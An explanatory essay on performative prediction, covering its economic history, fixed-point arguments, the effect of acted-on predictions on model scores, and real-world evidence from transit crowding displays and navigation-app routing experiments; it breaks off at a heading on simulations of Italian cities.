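# When public predictions change the behaviour they predict

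## How a published prediction changes its own outcome

A performative prediction is a prediction that has a causal effect on the outcome it predicts. When a traffic service forecasts a clear road, for example, drivers turn onto that road and it fills up. Forecasts of natural events usually have no such effect. A rain forecast leads people to carry umbrellas, but it doesn't change whether it rains. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the machine-learning term to the philosophy of language, where "performative" describes sentences that carry out an act when someone speaks them, such as "I apologise".

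Whether a forecast is performative, meaning that it influences its own outcome, depends on what it predicts. A storm forecast does not affect the storm, but a forecast of the damage can reduce the damage, because people who believe it board up their windows.

A prediction is self-defeating if people's response to it makes the predicted outcome less likely, as with the clear road, and self-fulfilling if their response makes it more likely. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the 1940s, described a bank run in which depositors hear that the bank will fail, withdraw their money, and so cause the failure. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that brought the subject into machine learning, gives the example of a lender who estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which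 makes default more likely.

People often make a prediction so that they can stop it from coming true, as when a hospital predicts illness in order to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the goal of predicting accurately from the goal of moving events towards a particular result. A forecaster can achieve either goal without the other.

### The dispute over economic forecasts

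Economists argued about this long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that any economic forecast published with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that made it wrong (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*). Ludwig von Mises gave an example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom will last until December, they try to sell before December, and the boom ends early.

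If the forecaster allows for this reaction by naming an earlier month, people sell earlier still. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes plans to ride to Dover, but Moriarty will expect that and wait there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. Moriarty will expect that too, and so on without end.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani replied with a paper on prices, *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon replied with one on election forecasts. Such forecasts can draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect on behaviour because the forecaster keeps it secret, from a public one. They asked when a public prediction could influence behaviour and still come true.

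Whether a published forecast can come true depends on the response function $R$, which gives the outcome $R(f)$ that follows once people have seen the forecast $f$. A forecast is consistent if it still comes true after people have reacted to it. In that case $R(f) = f$, and $f$ is called a fixed point of $R$. The 1954 papers proved that at least one consistent forecast exists if the outcome stays within a bounded range and $R$ is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

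### A worked example with two trains

Suppose that 1,000 passengers choose each morning between train A and train B, which leave a few minutes apart. A display on the platform shows a forecast $f$ of the number who will board train A. The passengers respond according to this rule:

$$R(f) = 700 - 0.5\,(f - 500)$$

When the display forecasts 500 passengers for train A, an even split, nobody has a reason to change trains, and 700 people board train A because it suits them better. For every two passengers added to the forecast, one more person switches to train B.

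With no display, the operator has counted 700 people on train A every morning, so it publishes a forecast of 700. Passengers see that train A will be crowded, 100 of them switch, and 600 board. The forecast matched every past count but is 100 too high on its first day. If the operator then publishes 600, 650 people board. The consistent forecast, which equals the number who board after seeing it, solves $f = 700 - 0.5(f - 500)$, which gives $1.5f = 950$ and $f \approx 633$.

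| Displayed forecast for train A | Passengers who board train A | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 700 | 200 too low |
| 600 | 650 | 50 too low |
| 633 | about 633 | none |
| 700 | 600 | 100 too high |
| 900 | 500 | 400 too high |

When the forecast is a single number, the general argument uses the gap between outcome and forecast, $R(f) - f$. The gap cannot be negative at a forecast of 0, because the number of people boarding cannot be negative, and it cannot be positive at a forecast of 1,000, because there are only 1,000 passengers. In this example the gaps are 950 and −550. If $R$ is continuous, the gap cannot change from positive to negative without passing through zero (the intermediate value theorem), and a forecast where the gap is zero comes true. Forecasts of several quantities at once need a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

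This argument does not require the forecaster to find the right forecast by repeated correction. The philosopher Roger Buck had supposed that it did, and that correct public prediction would be possible if the successive corrections converged. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Buck had misunderstood their theorem. The train example shows that a consistent forecast can exist even when repeated correction does not lead to it. An operator who always publishes the previous day's count goes from 700 to 600, 650 and 625, halving the error each day. If passengers were three times as responsive, with 1.5 in place of 0.5 in the rule, the same habit would produce 700, 400, 850 and 175, and the errors would grow even though a forecast of 580 would be consistent.

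### What the existence proof leaves out

An operator can know that a consistent forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If half of the responsive passengers stopped looking at the display, the 0.5 in the rule would become 0.25 and the consistent forecast would rise from 633 to 660. Belief probably depends on how accurate earlier forecasts were, so the function may change while the operator is measuring it.

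Palacio-Vera's own model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. People in the model revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits in the group, a forecaster who could predict correctly in private can also do so in public, even without knowing how many people believe the forecast. With only trackers, the obstacle is getting people to believe the forecast. If everyone believes it, it comes true, even where no correct private prediction was available.

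A forecaster who keeps updating a forecast to match the latest result faces another difficulty, because more than one forecast may be able to come true. If people only ever respond as the train passengers do, the outcome falls as the forecast rises, so only one forecast can come true. But a bank with 1,000 depositors could have several. Suppose that 50 people withdraw their money if the published forecast is 200 withdrawals or fewer, and 950 do if it is 800 or more. In between, each additional withdrawal forecast leads to 1.5 more actual withdrawals. Forecasts of 50, 500 and 950 would then all come true. A forecaster who starts at 400 and publishes each day's result as the next forecast ends with an accurate forecast of 50, and the bank is safe. One who starts at 600 ends with an equally accurate forecast of 950.

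Oesterheld and colleagues discuss this choice in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). If a forecaster treats the current outcome as given and tries to match it, the consistent forecast it reaches depends on accidents such as its starting point. If it instead maximises its accuracy score while taking its own influence into account, it can prefer one of these futures over another.

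Continuity is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because decisions based on a cut-off can violate it. Suppose a ward treats every patient whose published risk is 20% or more, and treatment cuts the true risk from 30% to 10%. Publishing any risk of 20% or more leads to treatment and a true risk of 10%, while publishing a lower one leaves the true risk at 30%, so no single published number can be correct. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that school counsellors often work this way, giving extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of success falls below a cut-off.

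The cosmologist John D. Barrow made a broader objection in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, arguing that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. He is strictly right, as the two trains show, because a third of a passenger cannot board. With 1,000 people the failure amounts to a rounding error, but it becomes serious when one decision depends on one number, as on the ward.

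In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo gives a modern method for finding the forecast that works even where the response jumps. The forecaster makes predictions one at a time, observes the outcome each one produces, and corrects for accumulated error. The forecaster stores every version of the forecasting rule, then picks one at random for each new case. After $n$ observed cases, the remaining gap between forecasts and outcomes is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data roughly halves it. The random choice allows the method to work despite the jump. On the ward, a forecaster could publish 19.9% half of the time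 and 20% the other half. Half of the patients would go untreated with a risk of 30% and half would receive treatment with a risk of 10%, so 20% of the patients with a published risk of "about 20%" would fall ill.

That forecast matches outcomes but allocates treatment by coin toss, so consistency does not make a forecast good. Perdomo proves this with an extreme case, a yes-or-no event whose probability is always 0.01 closer to one half than the published forecast. The forecast that matches outcomes is about one half, and its average squared error is 0.25, the worst available. Forecasting 0 or 1 reduces the error to 0.01, because the outcome then becomes nearly certain. The trains are a simpler example. An operator who cares about crowding would do best to display 900, which splits the passengers evenly but is wrong by 400. Passengers would soon notice the error, and the response function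 would change.

### From one forecast to a predictive model

A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each case, based on facts such as a borrower's income and payment history. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its average error on past cases is small. The standard theory assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, whichever model is in use.

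Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and replaced the single fixed source of data with a distribution map. For a model with parameters $\theta$ (theta), the map gives $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data that would arise if that model were deployed. This distribution covers all the combinations of facts and outcomes that would occur, and how often each would occur. The distribution map plays the same role for a model as the response function does for one public forecast.

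A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Here $z$ is one case, with its facts and its outcome, $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on that case, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases drawn from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The parameters $\theta$ affect both the predictions and the data, whereas in ordinary machine learning they affect only the predictions.

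The train example is the simplest case, with a single number as the model and squared error as the loss. Measured against the old counts, from mornings without a display, a forecast of 700 has an error of zero and a forecast of 633 has an error of about 4,400. Measured against the counts that result when each forecast is displayed, 700 has an error of 10,000 and 633 has an error of zero. An operator who compared the two on historical records would wrongly choose 700, and more records of the same kind would not help.

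Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning means fitting the data as they are now, and steering means shifting the data so that errors are smaller. Perdomo's forecast of 0 or 1 reduces its error entirely by steering. A company that ranks videos by how likely people are to watch them can improve its predictions either by discovering viewers' tastes or by narrowing them, and it's impossible to tell which has happened from the average error alone.

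The distribution map deliberately leaves out every cause of change in the data other than the deployed model. It also assumes that deploying the same model twice yields the same data both times, which fails when people have learned to distrust a display. The map does not provide a way to find a good model. Developers usually retrain on the new data and hope that the model eventually stops changing, but even a model that retraining leaves unchanged may not have the lowest performative risk.

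### When each person receives a separate prediction

The economists of the 1950s considered a single forecast that everybody could read. A risk model issues thousands of predictions, each about one person and often read only by a lender, doctor or teacher, whose decisions then affect that person. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats each prediction as a direct cause of the outcome for the individual it concerns. Its examples include house-price estimates that affect sale prices and severity scores that affect patients' chances of survival by guiding treatment.

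Each person then has, in effect, a separate response function. A low predicted chance of graduating may get one pupil a tutor but do nothing for another whose school has none. The average prediction across a population can look right even when the model underestimates the chances of pupils who got help and overestimates those of others. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), Kim and Perdomo study this kind of case, where the prediction changes what happens to a person but not their recorded history.

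Recorded facts can change too. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe borrowers who alter their payment patterns once they know a model is scoring them, and a family that buys books because the number of books at home is used to predict a child's success. The model is then applied to people whose records no longer mean what they did in the training data.

Some individual predictions also affect other people. When a navigation app sends one driver down a side street, it slightly slows everyone already there, so it works much like the platform display even though each driver receives a private recommendation. By contrast, a loan model that raises one borrower's interest rate hardly changes the next borrower's default risk.

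### Two ways to score a model

Studies of deployed models mostly report two measures, and performative effects distort both.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model scores five patients for the risk of getting worse. The two who get worse have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and the three who stay well have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who gets worse with one who stays well. The patient who gets worse has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

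Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk and 20 of them get worse, it is calibrated at that level. If 35 get worse, its 20% predictions are too low. A model can have good calibration and a poor AUC, or the reverse. Halving every score in the five-patient example would not change the ranking, so the AUC would stay at 0.83, but any calibration the scores had would be lost.

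If the staff act on the scores and treat the patient with 0.8 early, that patient stays well. Only the patient with 0.4 gets worse, and that patient scores higher than just two of the four well patients. The AUC therefore drops to 0.5, no better than guessing, even though the model helped to save someone. If the staff instead read a high score as a sign that care is futile, and withdraw care from the patients with 0.8 and 0.6, both get worse, as does the patient with 0.4. All three score higher than every patient who stays well, so the AUC is a perfect 1.

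## Crowding information for train and bus passengers

Many passengers now face the choice between two trains in real life, guided by a platform display or a label in an app. Operators publish crowding information so that people will avoid the fullest carriages, trains and buses. If enough people do, the fullest carriage is emptier than it would have been, so a crowding forecast that works is to some degree self-defeating.

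### How operators estimate crowding

Many railways estimate the number of passengers in each carriage from its weight. Sensors weigh the carriage, and software subtracts its empty weight and divides the rest by an assumed weight per person, which on the Stockholm metro is 78 kg including luggage. *Modelling the effects of real-time crowding information in urban public transport systems* (Drabicki, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) lists other sources of data, including counters above the doors, fare cards, security cameras, wireless signals from phones and reports that passengers send through an app.

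The simplest methods of forecasting a train's load average the loads of past days or assume that the next train will be as full as the last one. Drabicki and colleagues summarise Erik Jenelius's tests on Stockholm metro data, in which past loads alone predicted crowding correctly up to about 60% of the time. With live data from earlier trains and from stations up the line, accuracy rose above 90% in the last few minutes before departure. The tests used recorded loads, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts would be once passengers had seen them.

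Ticket data make it possible to predict further ahead. *Real-time Predictive Analytics for Improving Public Transportation Systems' Resilience* (Noursalehi and Koutsopoulos, 2016) describes a prototype for London's Central line. The system groups past days with similar patterns of arrivals at each station and fits a forecasting model to each group. During the day, it finds the group that best matches the ticket data so far and allows for events such as football matches. It then predicts how many people will enter each station in the next 15 and 30 minutes and where they will go. A simulation of these passengers and the trains estimates the load of each train, the number of people waiting on each platform and the number who won't be able to board. Every 15 minutes, the system compares its forecasts with the new data and corrects itself.

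A passenger who sees a crowding forecast can walk to another carriage, wait for a later service, take another route or travel at another time. STO's *Space availability on buses*, a page from the bus operator in Gatineau, Quebec, suggests waiting if the next bus is full and the one after it has room. Walking along a platform takes little effort, but travelling at another time may mean being late for work, so evidence about one response doesn't apply to the others.

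### The Stockholm pilot

In 2020 Drabicki and colleagues knew of only one field study of how passengers respond to crowding displays, a pilot on the Stockholm metro in May 2015. The pilot ran from 15:30 to 17:30 on six weekday afternoons at Tekniska Högskolan, a station beside a university campus. Most passengers enter that platform at its south end, and several later stations have popular exits at the same end, so the first of the train's three cars gets the most crowded.

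In the pilot, an observer at the station before Tekniska Högskolan judged how full each car was as the train left and radioed this to an operator at Tekniska Högskolan, a little over two minutes before the train arrived there. A projector showed each car in green (fewer than 150 passengers), orange (150 to 250) or red (more than 250). Until the train had left the previous station, the screen showed historical averages. For part of each afternoon, a loudspeaker announced the same information.

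Researchers filmed about 3,000 passengers and found that roughly 31% visibly noticed the screen. Of the 118 passengers they interviewed, 97% understood the display and 85% called it useful or very useful. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate that about 25% of passengers noticed, understood and valued the information. This assumes that the people interviewed had the same opinions as those who looked up without prompting.

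The researchers checked whether anyone moved by comparing 57 trains from the test with 72 trains from the same days in 2014. Few people get off at this station, so the change in each car's weight showed roughly how many had boarded it. On average the display made no significant difference. The share of passengers boarding the first car was 55.3% in 2014 and 54.7% during the test.

The researchers had expected a larger effect on crowded trains, so they split the sample at the median arriving load of 270 passengers. Above that load, the share of passengers boarding the first car was 4.3 percentage points lower with the display, and the share boarding the second car was 4.1 points higher. About four in every 100 boarding passengers therefore seem to have chosen the second car over the first. The display had no significant effect on the third car, which was usually the emptiest. On less crowded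 trains, the first car's share rose by 2.8 points, which could easily be chance. This rise offset the fall on crowded trains in the overall average.

This is weak evidence of a small shift. If the display had no effect, a change as large as the one in the first car would occur about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. For the second car the figure is 3%. When the researchers used each train's exact load instead of the split at 270, they found no significant effect. They also found none when they compared the test with a week in late April 2015, although that comparison had only 28 trains and the changes went in the same direction.

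The comparison with the previous year is also imperfect, because the second car arrived with an average of 101 passengers in 2014 but only 75 during the test. People may therefore have chosen it because they could see the space, rather than because of the crowding information. When the researchers looked only at crowded trains, they found no significant difference between the two periods in how arriving passengers were spread across the cars, but they had so few trains that they could have missed a real difference.

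Another doubt is that the display probably showed some of the "crowded" trains as three green cars, which gave passengers no reason to move. A train carrying 270 people, spread in the usual way, would have had about 124 in its first car, which counts as green. According to the weight data, no car arrived with 250 or more passengers, so none should have been shown in red.

Even if the result were firm, six afternoons at one lopsided platform would not show how passengers behave after months with a display. A small effect is plausible, even though 95% of respondents in one survey said they would move to an emptier carriage if they had this kind of information. Passengers have other reasons for standing where they do. In Seoul, 70% of the metro passengers who chose their car deliberately did so to shorten the walk at their destination, and only 13% for comfort.

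The Stockholm display avoided part of the problem with self-defeating forecasts because it showed how full each car was before anyone at the station boarded, which waiting passengers could not change. They still had to guess how full each car would be on departure, which mattered more for their journey and depended on which cars they chose.

### Changing route or travel time

*The effect of crowding level information provision on the revealed route choice* (Kapatsila, Bahamonde-Birke and colleagues, 2025) examines the routes that people in Metro Vancouver actually chose in Transit, a trip-planning app. Over five days in April 2022, 2,931 users made 5,581 choices from 23,598 suggested routes. The app used past ridership to label each route "not crowded", "some crowding" or "crowded", and gave a whole route the label of its most crowded leg. Kapatsila's doctoral thesis, *The Use of Behavioural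 Insights for Crowding Management on Public Transit* (2024), contains an earlier version of the work with full details of the data.

The researchers estimated how much extra travel time would deter passengers as much as each crowding label did, after allowing for differences in cost, transfers and type of service. In the thesis, "some crowding" was equivalent to 6.3 extra minutes and "crowded" to 7.1. On an average trip of 38.5 minutes, these multiply the travel time by 1.16 and 1.18. In the 2025 article, the multiplier for a crowded rapid-transit vehicle is 2.23, so ten minutes on board feel like about 22, while a crowded trip on an ordinary bus feels almost six minutes longer. The thesis counted a vehicle as crowded from 90% occupancy and the article from 100%, so their figures are not directly comparable.

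Both versions found that people were less likely to choose a route labelled as crowded than a similar one without the label. Neither can isolate the effect of the label, because every user saw the labels. Regular riders may avoid a packed bus from experience, and a label based on past ridership would usually agree with that experience. To separate the effect of the label from that of experience, researchers would need data on similar riders who saw no labels.

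The app also had too few users to change crowding much. About 12,000 people in the region used it each day, while passengers made about half a million journeys a day, so Kapatsila estimated that only about 2% of riders could have used it.

Travelling at another time is harder for commuters. *Estimating Rail Commuter Preferences under Endogenous Crowding* (Fujishima and Matsumoto, 2026) used 2015 survey data to study a line into central Tokyo, and treated crowding as a result of the commuters' own choices. It estimated that commuters dislike arriving one minute earlier than desired as much as 0.39 minutes of travel, and arriving one minute late as much as 0.49 minutes. At a crowding rate of 100%, crowding adds the equivalent of only 0.04 minutes to each minute on the train.

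By those figures, crowding on a 30-minute ride is as bad for a commuter as 1.2 extra minutes of travel, and a commuter would accept arriving only about three minutes early to avoid it. The crowding estimate varied with the model and fell to zero in some versions. If it is roughly right, many commuters with fixed hours would stay on the same train even with a perfect forecast.

### What simulations add

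Researchers have used simulations to study what would happen if most passengers had crowding information. *Modeling the effect of real-time crowding information (RTCI) on passenger distribution* (Peftitsi, Jenelius and Cats, 2022) simulated the whole Stockholm metro in the morning rush hour, with about 95,000 passenger trips an hour. The forecast for each car was the load of the same car on the previous train. Simulated passengers weighed a less crowded ride against a longer walk along the platform.

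When every simulated passenger used the information through an app, perceived time on board, which counts a minute in a crowded car as more than a minute, fell by 0.7%. Passengers also walked further, and the overall benefit was greatest when only half of them used the information. The forecast did not account for passengers' reactions to it, so when everyone acted on it, the crowding they met differed more from what they had expected than when fewer people did.

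The benefit also depended on passenger demand. It peaked when demand was at 120% of its current level, where the average ride felt 15 seconds shorter. Beyond that point, most of the network was so crowded that passengers could gain little by switching cars. Platform displays at ten busy stations with uneven boarding saved twice as much overall as displays at every station.

These gains are probably too high for regular commuters, who know from experience which cars fill up. Without a display, the simulated passengers expected every car to be uncrowded. Peftitsi and colleagues point out that the simulated move away from the fullest car is about as large as the one in the 2015 pilot, but this offers limited support for the simulation because the pilot's result is so uncertain.

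Other simulations also suggest that the benefit depends on how many people respond and how the operator produces the information. *Simulating the effects of real-time crowding information in public transport networks* found that a small sample network performed worse when everyone had the information. It also found that averaging data from several recent vehicles gave more accurate information than using only the latest one.

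Drabicki and colleagues (2020) found a more favourable result in a simulation of Kraków, where crowding information improved passengers' overall travel experience by 3% and reduced the effects of the worst overcrowding by about 30%. They also warned that the information could be substantially inaccurate.

Waiting for a later service may help more on buses, which tend to bunch. A late bus finds more people at each stop, takes longer to load and falls further behind, while the bus behind it catches up. *Mitigating bus bunching with real-time crowding information* (Drabicki, Kucharski and Cats, 2023) simulated a busy corridor in Warsaw where stops displayed the crowding on the next two buses. Passengers had a 30–70% chance of letting an overcrowded bus go. Severe overcrowding fell by about 40%, as did the number of times people were unable to board. The simulated choices came from a survey about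 hypothetical buses, and people may be less patient at a real stop.

### Predicting the response before publishing

An operator can also try to predict how passengers will react and build that into the forecast. *Predictive decision support platform and its application in crowding prediction* (Noursalehi, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2021) extended the earlier London work in this way. Its system uses simulated passengers to look for a forecast that will still be right after passengers react to it, so in the two-train example the operator could display 633 on the first morning.

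According to Drabicki and colleagues, earlier versions of the system showed passengers at a London Underground station whether boarding the next train was guaranteed, likely or unlikely. When simulated passengers were more willing to wait, fewer failed to board and trains were less overcrowded. The 2021 case study, also a simulation, found that the forecasts could reduce failed boardings and make better use of the trains' capacity. The earlier versions covered information at only one station and did not allow passengers to change route.

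The forecast's accuracy depends on the operator's estimate of how strongly passengers respond to it, but a rough estimate can still be better than none. Suppose the two-train operator assumes the usual response, but passengers are half as responsive. It displays a forecast of 633 passengers for train A, and 667 board, so the forecast is about 33 too low. If the operator had ignored the response and displayed 700, the forecast would have been 50 too high, because 650 people would have boarded.

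Simple labels can make an accurate prediction impossible. Suppose the display can show only "crowded", meaning more than 600 people on train A, or "not crowded". If passengers respond to "crowded" as they would to a forecast of 900, only 500 board and the label is false. If they respond to "not crowded" as they would to a forecast of 500, 700 board and that label is false too. A middle label for 550 to 700 people would be accurate if passengers responded to it as they would to a forecast between 500 and 800.

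### An accurate display or an even load

In the two-train example, the accurate forecast of 633 leaves the trains less evenly filled than a false one of 900.

| Display for train A | On train A | On train B | People on the average passenger's train |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 580 |
| 633 | 633 | 367 | about 535 |
| 900 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The false display reduces average crowding the most, followed by the accurate one. But whether a display is honest depends on what the operator believes when it publishes the number. An operator that displays 700 on the first morning because it expects 700 people to board is honest but wrong. If it displays 900 while expecting 500, it is deceiving its passengers, even if it wants to make them more comfortable.

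The false display is also less useful than it looks in the table. When the trains are equally full, 700 people prefer train A. If the display shows 900 people on train A, 200 of them take train B because they believe train A will be packed. They end up on a train that suits them less and is just as full, while those who stayed on train A get the extra space. If the display shows 633, only 67 people switch, and each of them gets the difference in crowding they expected.

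The deception would also become less effective. If half of the responsive passengers learned to ignore the display, showing 900 would leave 600 people on train A. The operator would then have trouble persuading those passengers to believe a genuine warning.

An operator that wants to spread passengers evenly can do so openly. It can ask people to take train B and explain why, charge less for that train, or change the station. Peftitsi and colleagues cite a metro platform in Santiago, Chile, where researchers installed a gate that let passengers walk in only one direction, which made better use of the trains' capacity.

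### Displays now in service

London and Sydney have had displays showing how crowded each carriage is for several years, and more cities are adding them. In October 2026 Delhi's metro operator extended its displays to the Pink Line. According to the Daily Pioneer's *Pink Line commuters can now check coach crowding before boarding* (2026), load sensors weigh each of a train's six coaches, and shortly before the train arrives, platform screens show how full each one is. The operator introduced the system on its Magenta Line in 2022 and credits it with spreading passengers more evenly, but the newspaper gives no figures for either line.

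The Toronto Transit Commission (TTC) has automatic passenger counters on nearly all of its buses and sends the results to trip-planning apps. The TTC's *Real-time Bus Occupancy Information* describes the information as "only a guideline".

Singapore's SMRT is developing a system that will use AI and fare-gate data to predict where crowds will form, according to AsiaOne's *SMRT to leverage AI, commuter data for crowd management, improving train deployment* (August 2026). The system is mainly for staff, who could run extra trains where it predicts a crowd. Those trains could prevent the crowd, making the prediction wrong even if no passenger saw it. The system is not yet in service, so its effect cannot be measured.

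The sensors that feed Delhi's displays also record how passengers spread out along the train, so the operator could measure the displays' effect without new equipment. If it kept the weight readings from before October 2026, it could compare them with later ones and check the result against a line whose displays had not changed. The comparison could cover thousands of trains, whereas the Stockholm test covered 57.

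## Route recommendations from navigation apps

A navigation app predicts how long each route will take and then recommends one, whereas a platform display gives every passenger the same information and leaves the choice to them.

### From speed data to a route

Navigation software divides the road network into thousands of short segments, most of which run from one junction to the next. Phones using the app report their positions, which show how fast traffic is moving on each segment. Wang (2026) reports in *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* that Google combines live information from users and historical data from governments.

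If a driver will reach a bridge in 40 minutes, the app has to predict how fast traffic there will be moving by then. For this it needs data on how speeds on the bridge usually change at that time of day, as well as live speeds. It estimates a route's travel time by dividing the length of each segment by the predicted speed and adding up the results. For example, a route with 2 km at 60 km/h and 1 km at 20 km/h takes two minutes plus three, or five in total.

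A search algorithm then compares possible routes and picks the one with the lowest total. The choice can depend on more than time. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) lists TomTom settings that balance time against distance or fuel. During the trip, an app can repeat the calculation with newer speeds and suggest a different route.

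An app's travel-time prediction can be wrong if it ignores the effect of the app's own advice. Suppose drivers can enter a city by an east bridge or a west bridge, and each trip takes 20 minutes plus 20 minutes times the share of drivers who choose that bridge. With an even split, both trips take 30 minutes. Now suppose 40% of drivers follow an app that sends them all over whichever bridge was faster at the last update, while the rest split evenly. If the east bridge was faster, it gets 70% of the traffic and takes 34 minutes to cross, while the west bridge takes 26. At the next update, the app predicts 26 minutes for the west bridge and sends its users there, but their trip takes 34.

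If only 10% of drivers followed the app, the trips would take 31 and 29 minutes, and the prediction would be wrong by two minutes instead of eight. The same prediction method therefore becomes less accurate as the app gains users. The app could avoid the error by sending half of its users over each bridge and predicting 30 minutes for both. A platform display can't give people different recommendations, because everybody reads the same screen.

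### User equilibrium and system optimum

Even perfectly accurate predictions can leave drivers with slow journeys. The standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads connecting the same two places. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do.

The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so a driver never loses time by choosing it. If all drivers reason like this, they all take the narrow road and spend 60 minutes on it. This is a user equilibrium, a pattern of traffic in which no driver could arrive sooner by changing route.

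The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest average travel time. If a share $x$ of drivers use the narrow road, the average in minutes is:

$$60(1-x) + 60x \cdot x = 60\,(1 - x + x^2)$$

The average travel time is lowest when $x = 1/2$. Half of the drivers then take 60 minutes and half take 30, for an average of 45. Selfish choices lead to a worse result because drivers consider their own travel time but not the delay they cause others. At the even split, one more driver moving to the narrow road would save 30 minutes but add a total of 30 minutes to the journeys of the drivers already on it. Each driver who moved after that would add more time to the others' journeys than they saved on their own.

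An accurate public forecast doesn't solve this problem. If an app showed everyone a forecast of 59 minutes for the narrow road, they would all take it and the trip would take 60. If the forecast were 61 minutes, nobody would take the narrow road. The only forecast that would come true is 60 minutes, with everybody on the narrow road, which is the user equilibrium.

An app could do better by sending some drivers along the wide road instead.

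| Share of drivers sent along the wide road | Minutes on the narrow road | Average minutes for all drivers | Minutes a diverted driver could save by switching back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 | none |
| 2% | 58.8 | 58.8 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 45 | 48.8 | 15 |
| 50% | 30 | 45 | 30 |

With 2% of drivers on the wide road, no journey is longer than before and nearly all are slightly shorter. At the system optimum, the diverted drivers could save half an hour by ignoring the app, and many probably would. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that today's services look for each driver's best route separately, because a service cannot force drivers to comply or predict whether they will.

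### Google's experiment in ten US cities

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment, also published in *Nature Cities*, in which Google tested a small diversion on real traffic. In each of ten major US cities, Google picked about 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or dense rush-hour traffic and increased the penalty its routing software gave them. When a trip would normally have used one of these segments, the app recommended another route if it had a similar travel time and similar types of road.

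For six months, each city alternated daily between the usual and the modified routing. Google switched whole cities rather than single trips because a change in congestion affects everyone on the road. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (Li and Johari, 2023) analyses this problem for services such as ride-hailing.

The modified routing changed the recommendation for under 2% of the trips Google observed. On the targeted segments, speeds rose by about 2% and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks.

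These gains are small for any one driver. A targeted stretch that used to take ten minutes would take about 12 seconds less, and a half-hour drive on typical affected roads about six seconds less. But the gains applied to everyone on those roads, including people who don't use Google Maps.

Moving a few cars can help because delay on a nearly full road rises faster than the number of cars. Moving a car from a jammed highway to a quieter road saves the highway's other drivers more time than it adds for drivers on the quieter road. In Atlanta, the modified routing spread traffic from the central highway over a larger number of roads, mostly around the edge of the city, with a small increase on each.

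The finding is fairly convincing because real drivers used real roads, and over six months of daily alternation, weather or roadworks are unlikely to have favoured one kind of routing. The estimate for all affected segments is less certain than the one for the targeted segments. Arora and Kreidieh describe the results across all affected segments as more diffuse but still positive, particularly at peak times. In their statistical model, each city's estimate also depends partly on data from the other cities, which makes the estimates steadier but less informative about the benefit to any particular city.

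Google was testing its own product and has an interest in showing that navigation apps can relieve congestion. Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment without access to Google's routing system.

The experiment measured traffic but did not test whether predicted travel times were accurate. The modified routing could have made those predictions slightly less accurate. If Google had based its predictions on days with the usual routing, it would have predicted ten minutes for a targeted stretch that took 9 minutes and 48 seconds with the modified routing.

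The experiment compared two kinds of Google Maps routing, so it doesn't show whether traffic is better with navigation apps than without them. Because the routing changed from day to day, the results also leave out slower responses, such as people driving more often once a road becomes quicker. Google's projection that a city could save thousands of tons of greenhouse-gas emissions a year may therefore be too high.

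### Simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome

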